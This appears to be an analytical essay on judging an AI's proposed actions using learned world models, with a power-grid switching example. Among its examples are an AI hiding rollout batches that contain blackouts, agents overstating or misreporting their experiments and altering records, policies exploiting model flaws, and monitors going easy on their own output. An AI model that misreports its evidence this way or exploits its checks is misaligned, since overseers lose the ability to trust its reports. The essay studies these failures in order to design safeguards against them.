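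Using disagreement among models as a warning assumes that models without evidence will make different mistakes, and that a change in the world will make the models' inputs unusual. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three models of a simulated robot that pushes a block around a table. When they made the floor slippery partway through, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but the disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm that went off in 5 percent of ordinary rollouts went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised the disagreement.

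To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in each model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all trace of the block's motion. The predictions hardly got worse, even on the slippery floor. The models had apparently learned not to use the block's motion, because the friction never changed during training and the current image was nearly enough to make the prediction. None of them used the information that would have revealed the slippery floor, so it could not make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, though they have not yet tried one.

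On a power grid, someone might have changed a protection relay's setting last month, after the training data were collected. The readings would look normal until the relay tripped, so five networks trained on the older records would all make nearly the same wrong prediction.

Unfamiliar actions are a fairer test, because the model at least receives the action as an input. When Khan and Šiljak gave the robot unusual action sequences, disagreement among the three models rose by a factor of only 1.2 after ten steps, while the error rose by a factor of 2.6. Disagreement was most useful one step ahead in familiar conditions, where its correlation with the size of the error was 0.56. By the fifteenth step of a rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, because the three models had much less training than the published version and the experiment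 covers a single task.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another way that disagreement can fail as a warning of error. They tested models of the kind used in *Dreamer* on four simulated control tasks, with five predictors in each ensemble. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first, as it should be. The rollout then drifted towards states that were common in training, and disagreement dropped to normal while the real error stayed high. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the environment. In the grid case, such a rollout would begin in a storm and drift to an ordinary afternoon, where the models would agree despite the high error.

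Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own models, where the disagreement kept growing with the horizon but became worse at picking out the bad predictions. How the signal fails seems to depend on the type of model, so a developer would have to test each one. Larger ensembles may help with some of this. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds five models too few for long rollouts and uses 100. But training more networks on the same four calm openings adds no new data.

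### Conformal prediction

A disagreement score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one that limits how often new cases from the same source will exceed it. The developers keep some cases out of training and calculate a score for each, such as the disagreement or the prediction error. Suppose they have 99 of these calibration cases and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent.

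The guarantee holds for any model and any score, even bad ones. It requires only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. A storm is not exchangeable with 99 calm days, and similarly, an AI that searches for the best-scoring action chooses actions differently from the operators. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) warns that the guarantee therefore does not automatically cover rollouts under a new policy.

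*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for unfamiliar states in a learned model. This guarantees that the system will classify familiar states as familiar at or above a chosen rate, which limits false alarms. The guarantee does not ensure that the system will detect unfamiliar states, because even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

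The developers could calibrate on line openings alone, but they would have too few cases. With four openings, the highest usable threshold is the largest of the four scores. A fifth opening has up to a one in five chance of exceeding it, so the strongest available guarantee is 80 percent. For a 99.9 percent guarantee, they would need 999 openings, all exchangeable with the one the AI proposes.

Another option is to measure the error between each prediction and what happens next. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, this error roughly doubled on the slippery floor, so it reflected the change that the disagreement had not. But the error can only be measured after the action, when the line is already open.

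Before the action, a cruder check, searching past records, may be more useful to the duty engineer than either detector. A robot's developers need a learned score because nobody can list every possible camera image, but a grid operator can search for earlier openings of this line, or of similar ones, in wind this strong. If the search finds none, the request is outside the envelope, however closely the models agree. Even if it finds 20, the engineer still has to ask what has changed on the grid since those openings.

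## When the AI that proposes an action also supplies the evidence

The duty engineer can search past records without the AI's help. Almost everything else in the request comes from the AI, which chose the line to open, ran the rollouts on its own world model and wrote the summary. This causes three problems. A search for the safest-looking plan favours plans whose risk the model underestimates. The AI's components can agree because they share a mistake. And the AI can choose which rollouts the engineer sees.

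### The best-looking plan looks too good

The bias from searching affects even an honest AI with a decent model. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University. Someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a planner compares *n* plans. Plan *i* has a true risk μ*ᵢ*, and the model's estimate is *Vᵢ* = μ*ᵢ* + *eᵢ*, where the error *eᵢ* averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, *c*. Let *s* be the plan that is truly the safest. The estimate for *c* can't be above the estimate for *s*, or the planner would have picked *s*. The estimate for *s* is right on average, and *c* can't truly be safer than *s*. So, writing E for an average over many such choices:

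E[*V_c*] ≤ E[*V_s*] = μ*_s* ≤ E[μ*_c*]

On average, then, the chosen plan's estimate is no higher than its true risk, and usually it is lower.

The size of the bias is easiest to calculate when all the plans have the same true risk and their errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The planner then simply picks the luckiest error. The average amount by which it underestimates the risk is:

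σ ∫ *x* · *n*φ(*x*)Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the normal density at *x*, Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *n* − 1 errors are all less favorable, and the factor *n* is there because any of the plans could have the most favorable error.

| Plans compared | How much safer the chosen plan looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

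Suppose the AI considers 100 switching plans, each of which would actually load a neighbouring line to 290 megawatts, and the line is rated for 300. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, the plan that looks safest will show a load of about 240, so the engineer will see a margin of 60 megawatts when the real margin is 10.

Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three options. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the options are equally good. With gaps of three standard deviations, it is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

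When one model makes all the predictions, its errors for different plans also won't be fully independent. An error that shifts every plan's prediction equally can't affect which plan is chosen. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 100 plans, the bias halves, to about 25 megawatts. But the common error remains in the estimate, and comparing plans won't reveal it.

The problem gets worse when some plans are unfamiliar. Suppose that all 100 plans still have a true load of 290 megawatts, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for 90 familiar plans and 30 for 10 unfamiliar ones. The planner will pick an unfamiliar plan about 98 percent of the time. So a search tends to select the actions with the least evidence behind them.

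### Correcting for the search

One check is to rerun the winning plan with new random draws. This removes the part of the bias that came from lucky draws, such as unusually mild gusts in the first set of rollouts. It can't remove the model's errors, because the same errors affect every run.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the Bayesian answer, which is to move each estimate towards what the planner expected before looking at it. Suppose experience shows that the true loads of candidate plans vary around 290 megawatts with a standard deviation of 10, while the model's errors have one of 20. The estimate then deserves a weight of:

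10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

A predicted load of 240 megawatts becomes 290 − 0.2 × 50, or 280 megawatts. This works well if both standard deviations are right. The standard deviation of the model's errors has to come from comparisons with real openings, and there are almost no such comparisons for storms.

Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty during the search. In the example with 10 unusual plans, the planner could add two standard deviations of error to every predicted load before comparing them. Unusual plans would then win only about one time in six. But if its error estimate is as small for unusual plans as for familiar ones, the planner adds the same 10 megawatts to every prediction and the choice doesn't change. The penalty is therefore only as reliable as the envelope detector's error estimates, and some of those detectors reported less uncertainty when the errors were growing.

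### A policy that learned to stop the fireballs

The best-known example of a policy exploiting a learned model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 games played at random, then trained a small policy entirely inside that model.

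In early experiments, the policy found ways to move that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the policy could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also had access to the model's internal state, which gave it more ways to find such flaws than a player who sees only the screen.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", which controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions, and tested each resulting policy in the real game:

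| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect imagined scores did slightly worse than random. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. That row is therefore more an example of a missing hazard than of a clever search. The row for 1.00 is closer to the grid case, because the model produced the hazard but still overestimated survival by about a third.

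Extra randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, and at a setting of 1.15 the policy did better in the real game than in the model. But finding out that 1.15 was the best setting required testing in the real game, because 0.10 produced the highest scores in the model.

### What later methods changed

Later methods mostly keep the policy away from places where the model is unreliable. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL ends the rollout at a very uncertain step and treats it as a bad outcome. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, the newer robot-training method WoVR starts its rollouts from selected frames along a task, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. It also keeps updating the world model as the policy changes. WorldSample selects which imagined experience the policy may learn from.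 The survey leaves open how strict this selection should be, since making it strict enough to exclude states the model can't predict also discards useful experience.

None of this has ended the problem. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes repairing models using preference judgements, still calls exploitation the central vulnerability of learning inside a model. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) shows where exploitable errors tend to be. It tests three families of released world models on 26 Atari games by pairing each imagined rollout with a real one with the same start and actions. A fixed detector reads rewards and game endings from both. To measure how much a single imagined step contributed to the error in the total score, the study replaces it with the real one. The errors were concentrated at the moments when the player scored or the game ended, and those moments didn't look wrong on screen. The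 actions came from recordings, so the study doesn't measure exploitation, but it suggests that an engineer who watches the rollouts could miss the errors that matter most, since a blackout is this kind of event.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, explains why exploitation is so hard to eliminate. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks any two policies in the opposite order from reality. If a small adjustment to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the adjustment form such a pair. To avoid this, every adjustment that helps in the model must also help in reality. The paper proves that a model with this property everywhere must rank all policies exactly as reality does, so any other model is exploitable unless it scores every policy the same. This holds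 whenever the planner can make small adjustments in every direction, even if it considers only nearly optimal policies.

The result says that a reversal exists, not that it is large or that a planner will find it. For the size, the same work gives a limit that some pairs of models reach. Suppose a plan scores one point for each step without a blackout. Let *H* be the effective number of steps the planner looks ahead, and δ the largest distance between the model's next-step distribution and the real one. Rearranged, the largest reversal that the limit allows is:

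*H*(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1 + 1/δ)

With a δ of 0.001 and 144 steps, the limit is 18 points out of 144. The model could score one plan 18 points above another that is really 18 points better. For a one-hour plan of 12 steps, the limit is only 0.13 points out of 12.

Short plans seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks a short way ahead and plans again after every step. On a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual scores differed little across 30 test episodes, which *Dream-MPC* attributes to the short horizon and constant replanning. This is an exception to the pattern, though on only one task. A grid AI could also replan every five minutes, as long as operators can still close the line again.

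### Checks that fail together

A request can come with several approvals. Suppose the world model predicts no blackout and a separate AI judge also rates the plan as safe. Each approves every safe opening and mistakenly approves 10 percent of dangerous ones. The engineer thinks one proposal in ten is dangerous.

If *m* is the rate of mistaken approvals and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' mistakes, the chance that both approve a dangerous opening is:

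*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that both approve a dangerous opening | Chance that an opening with both approvals is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% |

A single approval lowers the danger from 10 to 1.1 percent. If the correlation between the checks is 1, a second approval does not lower it further. If the correlation is 0.5, an engineer who assumes the checks are independent will underestimate the danger after two approvals by a factor of more than five.

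Engineers have many reasons to expect correlated mistakes in learned systems. Wang and colleagues describe models that use the same network to predict the future and choose the action, or that score behaviour using the same internal representation. A flaw in the shared part can affect every function that relies on it. Training can also correlate mistakes, because a policy that practised on a world model's rollouts has adapted to that model's errors. Testing the policy in the same model can therefore miss mistakes it learned there.

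An experiment with small language models shows how sharply a shared flaw can blind a check. As MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a newsletter, reports, researchers gave some models a hidden quirk about Italian food and others one about submarines. They then used "oracles", models that put another model's internal activity into words, to look for the quirks. Some oracles had a quirk themselves, and a control oracle had neither. These are approximate detection scores from the better of two methods:

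| Oracle | Finding the Italian-food quirk | Finding the submarine quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| With the Italian-food quirk | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| With the submarine quirk | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Each oracle was good at finding the other quirk and poor at finding its own. This held for all seven training methods tested. Planted quirks in small models are very different from errors about storms, but the experiment isolates the effect because the same oracle does better on one flaw than the other.

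Larger models also tend to judge their own work leniently. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and sometimes more biased. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that such a preference remains after researchers account for quality, and extends to models of the same family. The models may be favouring a familiar style rather than themselves. In either case, a model that favours plans like its own will tend to overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

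A judge seems to be biased more by having written something itself than by being told who wrote it. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which two coding agents graded 25 pieces of code, randomly labelled as written by Claude, Codex or a human. Neither agent clearly favoured its own company's label. But *Self-attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* reports that a monitor ranked faulty code below correct code 99 percent of the time when other models had written it, and only 89 percent of the time when the monitor had just written it itself. So a judge could do very well when tested on a fixed set of old plans and still be poor at judging plans it has just written.

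### A second model as the check

A judge that comes from another developer and has not seen the AI's earlier conversation avoids some of this bias. To check the prediction itself, the engineer needs a second world model trained on different data, which also helps against the optimizer's curse. In the example with 100 equal plans, the AI's model predicts a load of 240 megawatts for the winning plan, while a second model with independent errors will on average predict the true load of 290.

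Models trained on different data can still make the same mistakes, though. A model trained on another country's grid may have seen just as few openings during storms, since operators there avoid them too. The developers can test for shared mistakes by giving both models the same dangerous cases, such as past switching errors and bad plans from a power-flow simulator. If each model misses 10 of 100 cases and their mistakes are independent, there should be only about one case that both miss. If there are six, the second approval is much weaker evidence than it seems. The simulated cases can't reveal mistakes that the simulator also makes.

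The AI also must not use the second model to search for a plan. Suppose the model approves any plan with a predicted load below 260 megawatts, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. A plan with a true load of 290 megawatts has about a 7 percent chance of passing. If the AI submits 20 different plans with that load, the chance that at least one passes is 75 percent, assuming independent errors. The operator should therefore limit the number of submissions and show the engineer every rejected plan.

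### Which rollouts the engineer sees

An AI can mislead the engineer with rollouts that are all genuine. Suppose its model gives a 0.1 percent chance of a blackout in each rollout. In 10,000 rollouts there should be about ten blackouts. But the AI runs them in batches of 1,000, and a batch has a 37 percent chance of containing none:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After about 27 batches, the AI will have ten clean ones. It can then report 10,000 rollouts without a blackout and leave out the other 17,000. Using the rule of three, the engineer would conclude that the model's blackout probability is at most 0.03 percent, less than a third of the correct figure. The AI might do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by discarding the other batches as "failed runs" because a blackout looked like a software fault.

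Language-model agents make mistakes of this sort when they report on their own experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their work. As a result, 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models. On the grid, an agent could make the same kind of mistake by counting a rollout that crashed at step 40 as a night without a blackout. In another test, Epoch asked agents to invent a training method, and the best achieved 15 percent of a human method's gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

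Both tests show that a confident summary can be wrong without any outside pressure, but neither involved a safety case or shows how often an AI would misreport a prediction about a power grid. Case studies by Anthropic also include deliberate acts, such as agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. The researchers collected these cases as examples of what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate rates either.

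If the operator fixes the rollout plan beforehand, the AI loses most of its freedom to select its evidence. The plan has to state the number of rollouts, the version of the model, the range of weather and starting conditions, and what counts as a blackout or a failed run. In the batch example, the AI would have had to report the first 10,000 rollouts, with their ten or so blackouts. The operator should draw the random seeds only after the AI commits to an action. Otherwise the AI could search for an action that happens to do well with those seeds.

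Full logs would also have exposed the 17,000 missing rollouts, but only if the AI could neither write nor edit them. Otherwise the operator would still be relying on the AI's word. The simplest arrangement is probably for a program controlled by the operator to take the proposed action, run the agreed rollouts, store them and count the blackouts. This would take fairly little effort, and it would prevent both dishonest and careless reports by the AI, because the AI would no longer do the reporting. It wouldn't help if the simulation model were wrong, because the program would get the same clean result.

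### How regulators treat applicants who test their own products

Regulators rarely run all the tests themselves, because the applicant usually has the money, equipment and knowledge. Regulators differ in how they make the applicant's results believable.

Drug companies run their own clinical trials, but the FDA sees the protocols in advance, can inspect the sites and receives the detailed data. Companies must also register most trials publicly. In 2008, Turner and colleagues showed why full access matters by comparing the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, about half, but 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive. Doctors who read only the journals therefore got too favorable a picture of the drugs, as an engineer would of an AI's action after seeing only the clean batches.

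Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can later buy cars, test them and order recalls. The European Union requires approval before sale, and for driverless vehicles its authorities conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Checking after sale suits products that fail a few at a time. But disconnecting the wrong power line can black out a region, so the European approach is the better model for the grid.

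Official tests can still give false results if the product can recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. For the same reason, some checks on a grid AI should look to it like ordinary requests.

US aviation authorities let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on the government's behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Congress then gave the authorities more control over the employees who do this work. Boeing's employees understood the aircraft in a way outsiders might not have, but they worked for the company that needed the approval.

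An outside assessor for the grid AI should therefore not depend on its developer for pay or future work, and should choose at least some of the tests. Organisational independence isn't enough, because an assessor who reruns the AI's world model can confirm that the AI reported its rollouts correctly but will repeat every error in the model. An engineer from the operator's own planning department, with a power-flow simulator and the switching records, could be a better check on the prediction. The assessor also needs to test the model and the reporting program before the storm, because nobody from outside will have time to review a request that arrives twelve hours before the storm is over. Afterwards, the assessor needs to compare the logs with what happened.

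### The cost of discarding the AI's model

A developer could reply that refusing to use the AI's model because the AI has a stake in the decision would also cause blackouts. The model may be the best predictor anyone has, and it may combine weather, demand and equipment records that no engineer could examine in time.

The reply is right that refusing proposals can do harm. Suppose the AI proposes 100 line openings over several years. In five cases, opening the line would prevent a blackout, and in two others it would cause one. Accepting every proposal would lead to two blackouts, while refusing them all would lead to five.

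Now add an independent check that stops one of the two bad openings but also wrongly blocks 10 percent of the good ones. One bad opening still goes ahead, and on average the check blocks half of one opening that the grid needed:

1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.5 blackouts

The check is slightly better than accepting every proposal, but it would be worse if it blocked more than 20 percent of the good openings. An assessor who rejects anything unusual could easily block more than that.

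However, the example doesn't justify accepting the AI's figures without checking them. A model can be the best available on average and still be badly wrong about the plan its own search selected. The operator can let the model search, because it may find plans no engineer would have thought of, and use other evidence to decide whether the selected plan is safe.

The two and the five in the example also have to come from outside the AI's rollouts. Records of earlier requests can help if the operator keeps the refused ones too. A refused request shows what happened with the line in service, and an accepted one shows what happened with it open. Neither shows what the other choice would have led to, so the operator still needs a power-flow study to estimate that.

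## Rehearsal as a reason to stop and as a reason to proceed

Suppose many of the rollouts had ended in a blackout instead of coming back clean, and the duty engineer knows the world model is often wrong. It would still be sensible to leave the line alone, even though a clean result from the same model would not have been enough to justify opening it. The usual argument is that a needless pause does little harm, while a prediction of success has to be right if someone is going to take an irreversible action based on it. This is roughly correct, but it depends on how much harm pausing or acting wrongly would do, and on what the engineer would have done without the rollouts.

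### False alarms and missed harms

Suppose a blackout costs the operator 1,000 units and a refusal costs 1, because a more expensive power plant has to run overnight. If *p* is the probability that opening the line causes a blackout, opening it costs 1,000*p* on average, so the engineer should open it only if *p* is below 0.1 percent.

The model is mediocre. It predicts a blackout for half of the dangerous openings and 5 percent of the safe ones. Without the model, the engineer would go ahead with a routine opening in calm weather, since only one in 2,000 of those is dangerous, and would refuse a storm opening, since one in 100 is dangerous.

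After a warning about a routine opening, the probability of a blackout is 0.5 percent, so 199 out of 200 such warnings are false. After a clean result for a storm opening, the probability falls from 1 percent to 0.53 percent. But both probabilities are about five times the limit, so the engineer should refuse in both cases.

| 10,000 openings | Blackouts | Safe openings refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
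| Routine, open every time | 5 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Routine, open unless the model warns | 2.5 | 500 | About 3,000 |
| Storm, refuse every time | 0 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Storm, open unless the model warns | 50 | 495 | About 50,500 |

The same model saves money when it can only stop openings, and it is a disaster when its silence permits them.

A clean result is weak evidence here because the model misses half of the dangerous cases. Even if it never gave a false alarm, a clean result would only halve the odds of a blackout. A clean result could justify opening the line in a storm only if the model missed fewer than about 9 percent of dangerous storm openings. The model would have to catch every one of more than 30 real dangerous storm openings to show this, by the rule of three. A warning is enough to justify stopping a routine opening if the model warns more than twice as often about dangerous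 openings as about safe ones.

### When waiting is dangerous

These sums assume that nothing bad happens if the line stays in service. Let *w* be the probability of a blackout in that case. Refusing then costs 1 + 1,000*w*, and opening the line is better whenever *p* is below *w* plus 0.1 percentage points. For the storm, this gives:

| Chance of a blackout with the line in service | If the model warns | If the rollouts are clean |
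|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.43% to 9.1% | Refuse | Open |
| Above 9.1% | Open | Open |

The asymmetry vanishes when *w* reaches 0.9 percent. Opening and refusing then have the same expected harm before any rollout, so either result tips the decision. Above 0.9 percent, the burden of proof shifts to leaving the line in service. At 3 percent, for example, a warning should stop the engineer only if the model warns at least three times as often about dangerous storm openings as about safe ones. This model meets that threshold, but one with four times as many false alarms would not.

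So "when in doubt, stop" is good advice only for someone who knows that stopping is safe.

### Robots with a consequence engine

Alan Winfield and colleagues built robots that use rehearsal mainly to rule actions out. Each has a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu tested it on a small wheeled robot. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible movements ten seconds ahead and rated the danger to the robot and to others. It used a conventional simulator with a hand-built copy of the arena, not a learned model.

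In one trial, a second robot stood in for a person and drove straight towards a virtual hole. The first robot left its own route and headed off the second in every run. The researchers then added another stand-in, also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the first robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that the robot had time to save one but "sometimes dithers". It set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other almost immediately, and turned round. Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists should provide it.

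Waiting was dangerous in this trial, and every change of plan took time. The robot would probably have saved more of the stand-ins if it had been required to finish each rescue it started unless another plan was much better. A grid AI would need a similar rule, because withdrawing its switching plan whenever a new batch of rollouts looked slightly worse could leave operators halfway through an operation.

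Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, had a robot cross a corridor in which five others were moving at random. In the baseline runs, the robot headed straight for the far end and avoided obstacles only when its sensors detected them. With the simulation engine, it ruled out any movement predicted to bring another robot within 22 centimetres. According to Winfield's summary, another robot was that close about 20 percent of the time in the baseline runs and never with the engine. The researchers did not count needless stops, but Scientific American reported that the crossing took 50 percent longer with the engine. That delay may be acceptable for a museum guide, but less so for a hospital robot in an emergency.

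The corridor robot's scoring rule used simulation only to rule movements out. Each movement had a base score for progress towards the goal. If the simulation predicted danger, the engine subtracted a penalty large enough to eliminate that movement. If it predicted none, the score stayed the same. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a later consequence engine, in a humanoid robot, as telling the robot what not to do. That description fits the corridor robot well, but in the rescues the engine also had to find a movement that would help.

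Predictions can also go wrong because another agent is predicting too. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes two robots with consequence engines that approached each other and passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the other run, each wrongly predicted that the other would keep going straight, and both turned into each other's path. They sorted it out after a brief "dance", but two neighbouring grid operators with similar AIs might not have time to correct such a mistake.

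### Latent safety filters

Latent safety filters do a similar job with a learned world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced them for failures that are hard to describe in equations. The developers train a classifier ℓ that gives a negative number when the model's internal state *z* represents a failure, such as a toppled stack of blocks. They then have the computer learn a value for every state:

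*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max_*a* *V*(*z*′)}

Here *z*′ is the state the world model predicts after action *a*. The value measures how safe the system is at the worst moment on the best available escape route. If it is below zero, the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts", in the words of *When World Models Lie* (2026). Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If that value is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy takes over and steers towards the highest value it can find.

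The filter inherits the world model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model with no training data on cars entering a certain danger zone. When the model simulates a car driving in, the car jumps to a safe place in the next image. The paper's remedy is to count a prediction as a failure when an ensemble disagrees too much about it, so that doubt about the model becomes a reason to stop.

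They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter faced 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
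| The same with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty-aware filter prevented about half of the failures, and the arm also succeeded more often. But the filter overrode more than a third of the actions, and the study doesn't report how many of those were safe. Overriding more actions doesn't guarantee fewer failures, because an override helps only if the backup is safer than the action it replaces. A filter trained by a different, conservative method overrode 55 percent of actions, and the arm still failed 41 percent of the time.

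The team also replayed 50 recorded Jenga attempts that had brought down a real tower. Fewer ended in a collapse with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the plain one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured needless stops directly. A planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, and a filter braked the ball whenever it refused an action. The researchers set each filter to let through about 2 percent of the hazardous actions in test data. One filter read the internal state of the planner's own world model, and another used a separate encoder trained only on which actions had been safe.

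| Filter | Safe actions refused in tests | Runs ending in a collision | Goals reached | Runs stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48% | 72% | 0% |
| Planner's own internal state | 30% | 4% | 39% | 61% |
| Separate encoder | 19% | 7% | 72% | 22% |

(The last two columns cover only the runs in which the ball could reach the goal.)

The planner's model had discarded the block's position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, so a pass from it is not evidence about where the block is. The filter still met its overall target of about 2 percent, but it let through 15 percent of the hazards the block caused.

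How strict a filter should be depends on the same costs as before. A slight variant of the separate-encoder filter refused 25 percent of safe actions when set to miss 0.5 percent of hazards, and 7 percent when set to miss 10 percent. If a grid filter had the same trade-off, the looser setting would cost the least of those tested for the routine openings above, and the stricter setting would cost the least for the storm openings. At the stricter setting, opening the line in a storm after a pass would even cost less than always refusing. But Mootz and colleagues set their thresholds using hazards from about 600 episodes, far more than the grid operator has, and their guarantee does not yet cover actions that a planner chooses.

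### Checks before a click or a command

A computer-use agent operates software by clicking, typing and running commands. Some of its mistakes do no visible harm at first. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed a computer's main version of Python to get one project running, and this broke other programs that relied on the old version.

SafePred, a safety filter, has a language model predict the next screen and the longer-term effect of each action, then compare the predictions with a list of safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

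Researchers tested SafePred on an agent that ran on GPT-4o. In WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in web pages, the agent kept to the policies in 55 percent of tasks without a filter and in 98 percent with SafePred. On OS-Harm, which also covers mistakes that the agent makes unprompted, the figure rose from 87 to 99 percent. A filter that judged the current situation without predicting anything reached 93 percent on both benchmarks. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of safe actions, but the agent still completed 98 percent of its tasks on WASP, up from 63 percent without a filter, apparently because its explanations also kept the agent from being distracted.

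The evidence about delayed harm is weaker than it looks from these figures. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unprotected agent already complied 93 percent of the time, and SafePred raised this to 100 percent. These percentages are consistent with a difference of three tasks out of 44.

Zhao and colleagues tested a gate modelled on SafePred with four newer language models and found smaller benefits. In digital office work, the gate raised every model's safety score by 3 to 10 points out of 100 but used about six times as much text. One model's task-completion score fell from 86 to 77. In simulated household tasks, the gate helped only one of the four models complete more tasks with confirmed safety.

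They also reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked the actions it would have allowed and vice versa. One model's safety score then rose from 85 to 90, while its completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a developer who reports only the harm prevented could make a useless filter look effective.

### When a pass becomes a licence

This argument assumes that a filter only blocks actions. Critics can object that this never holds in practice, because people and systems come to treat any action the filter doesn't block as approved. The mediocre model then ends up being used to approve actions, which it is unfit to do.

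In software, this is often true by design. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, describes a filter that labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and the agent executes allowed actions at once. SafePred works the same way. Planners like the one in *R-WoM* (2025) go further and use rehearsal explicitly as a reason to proceed.

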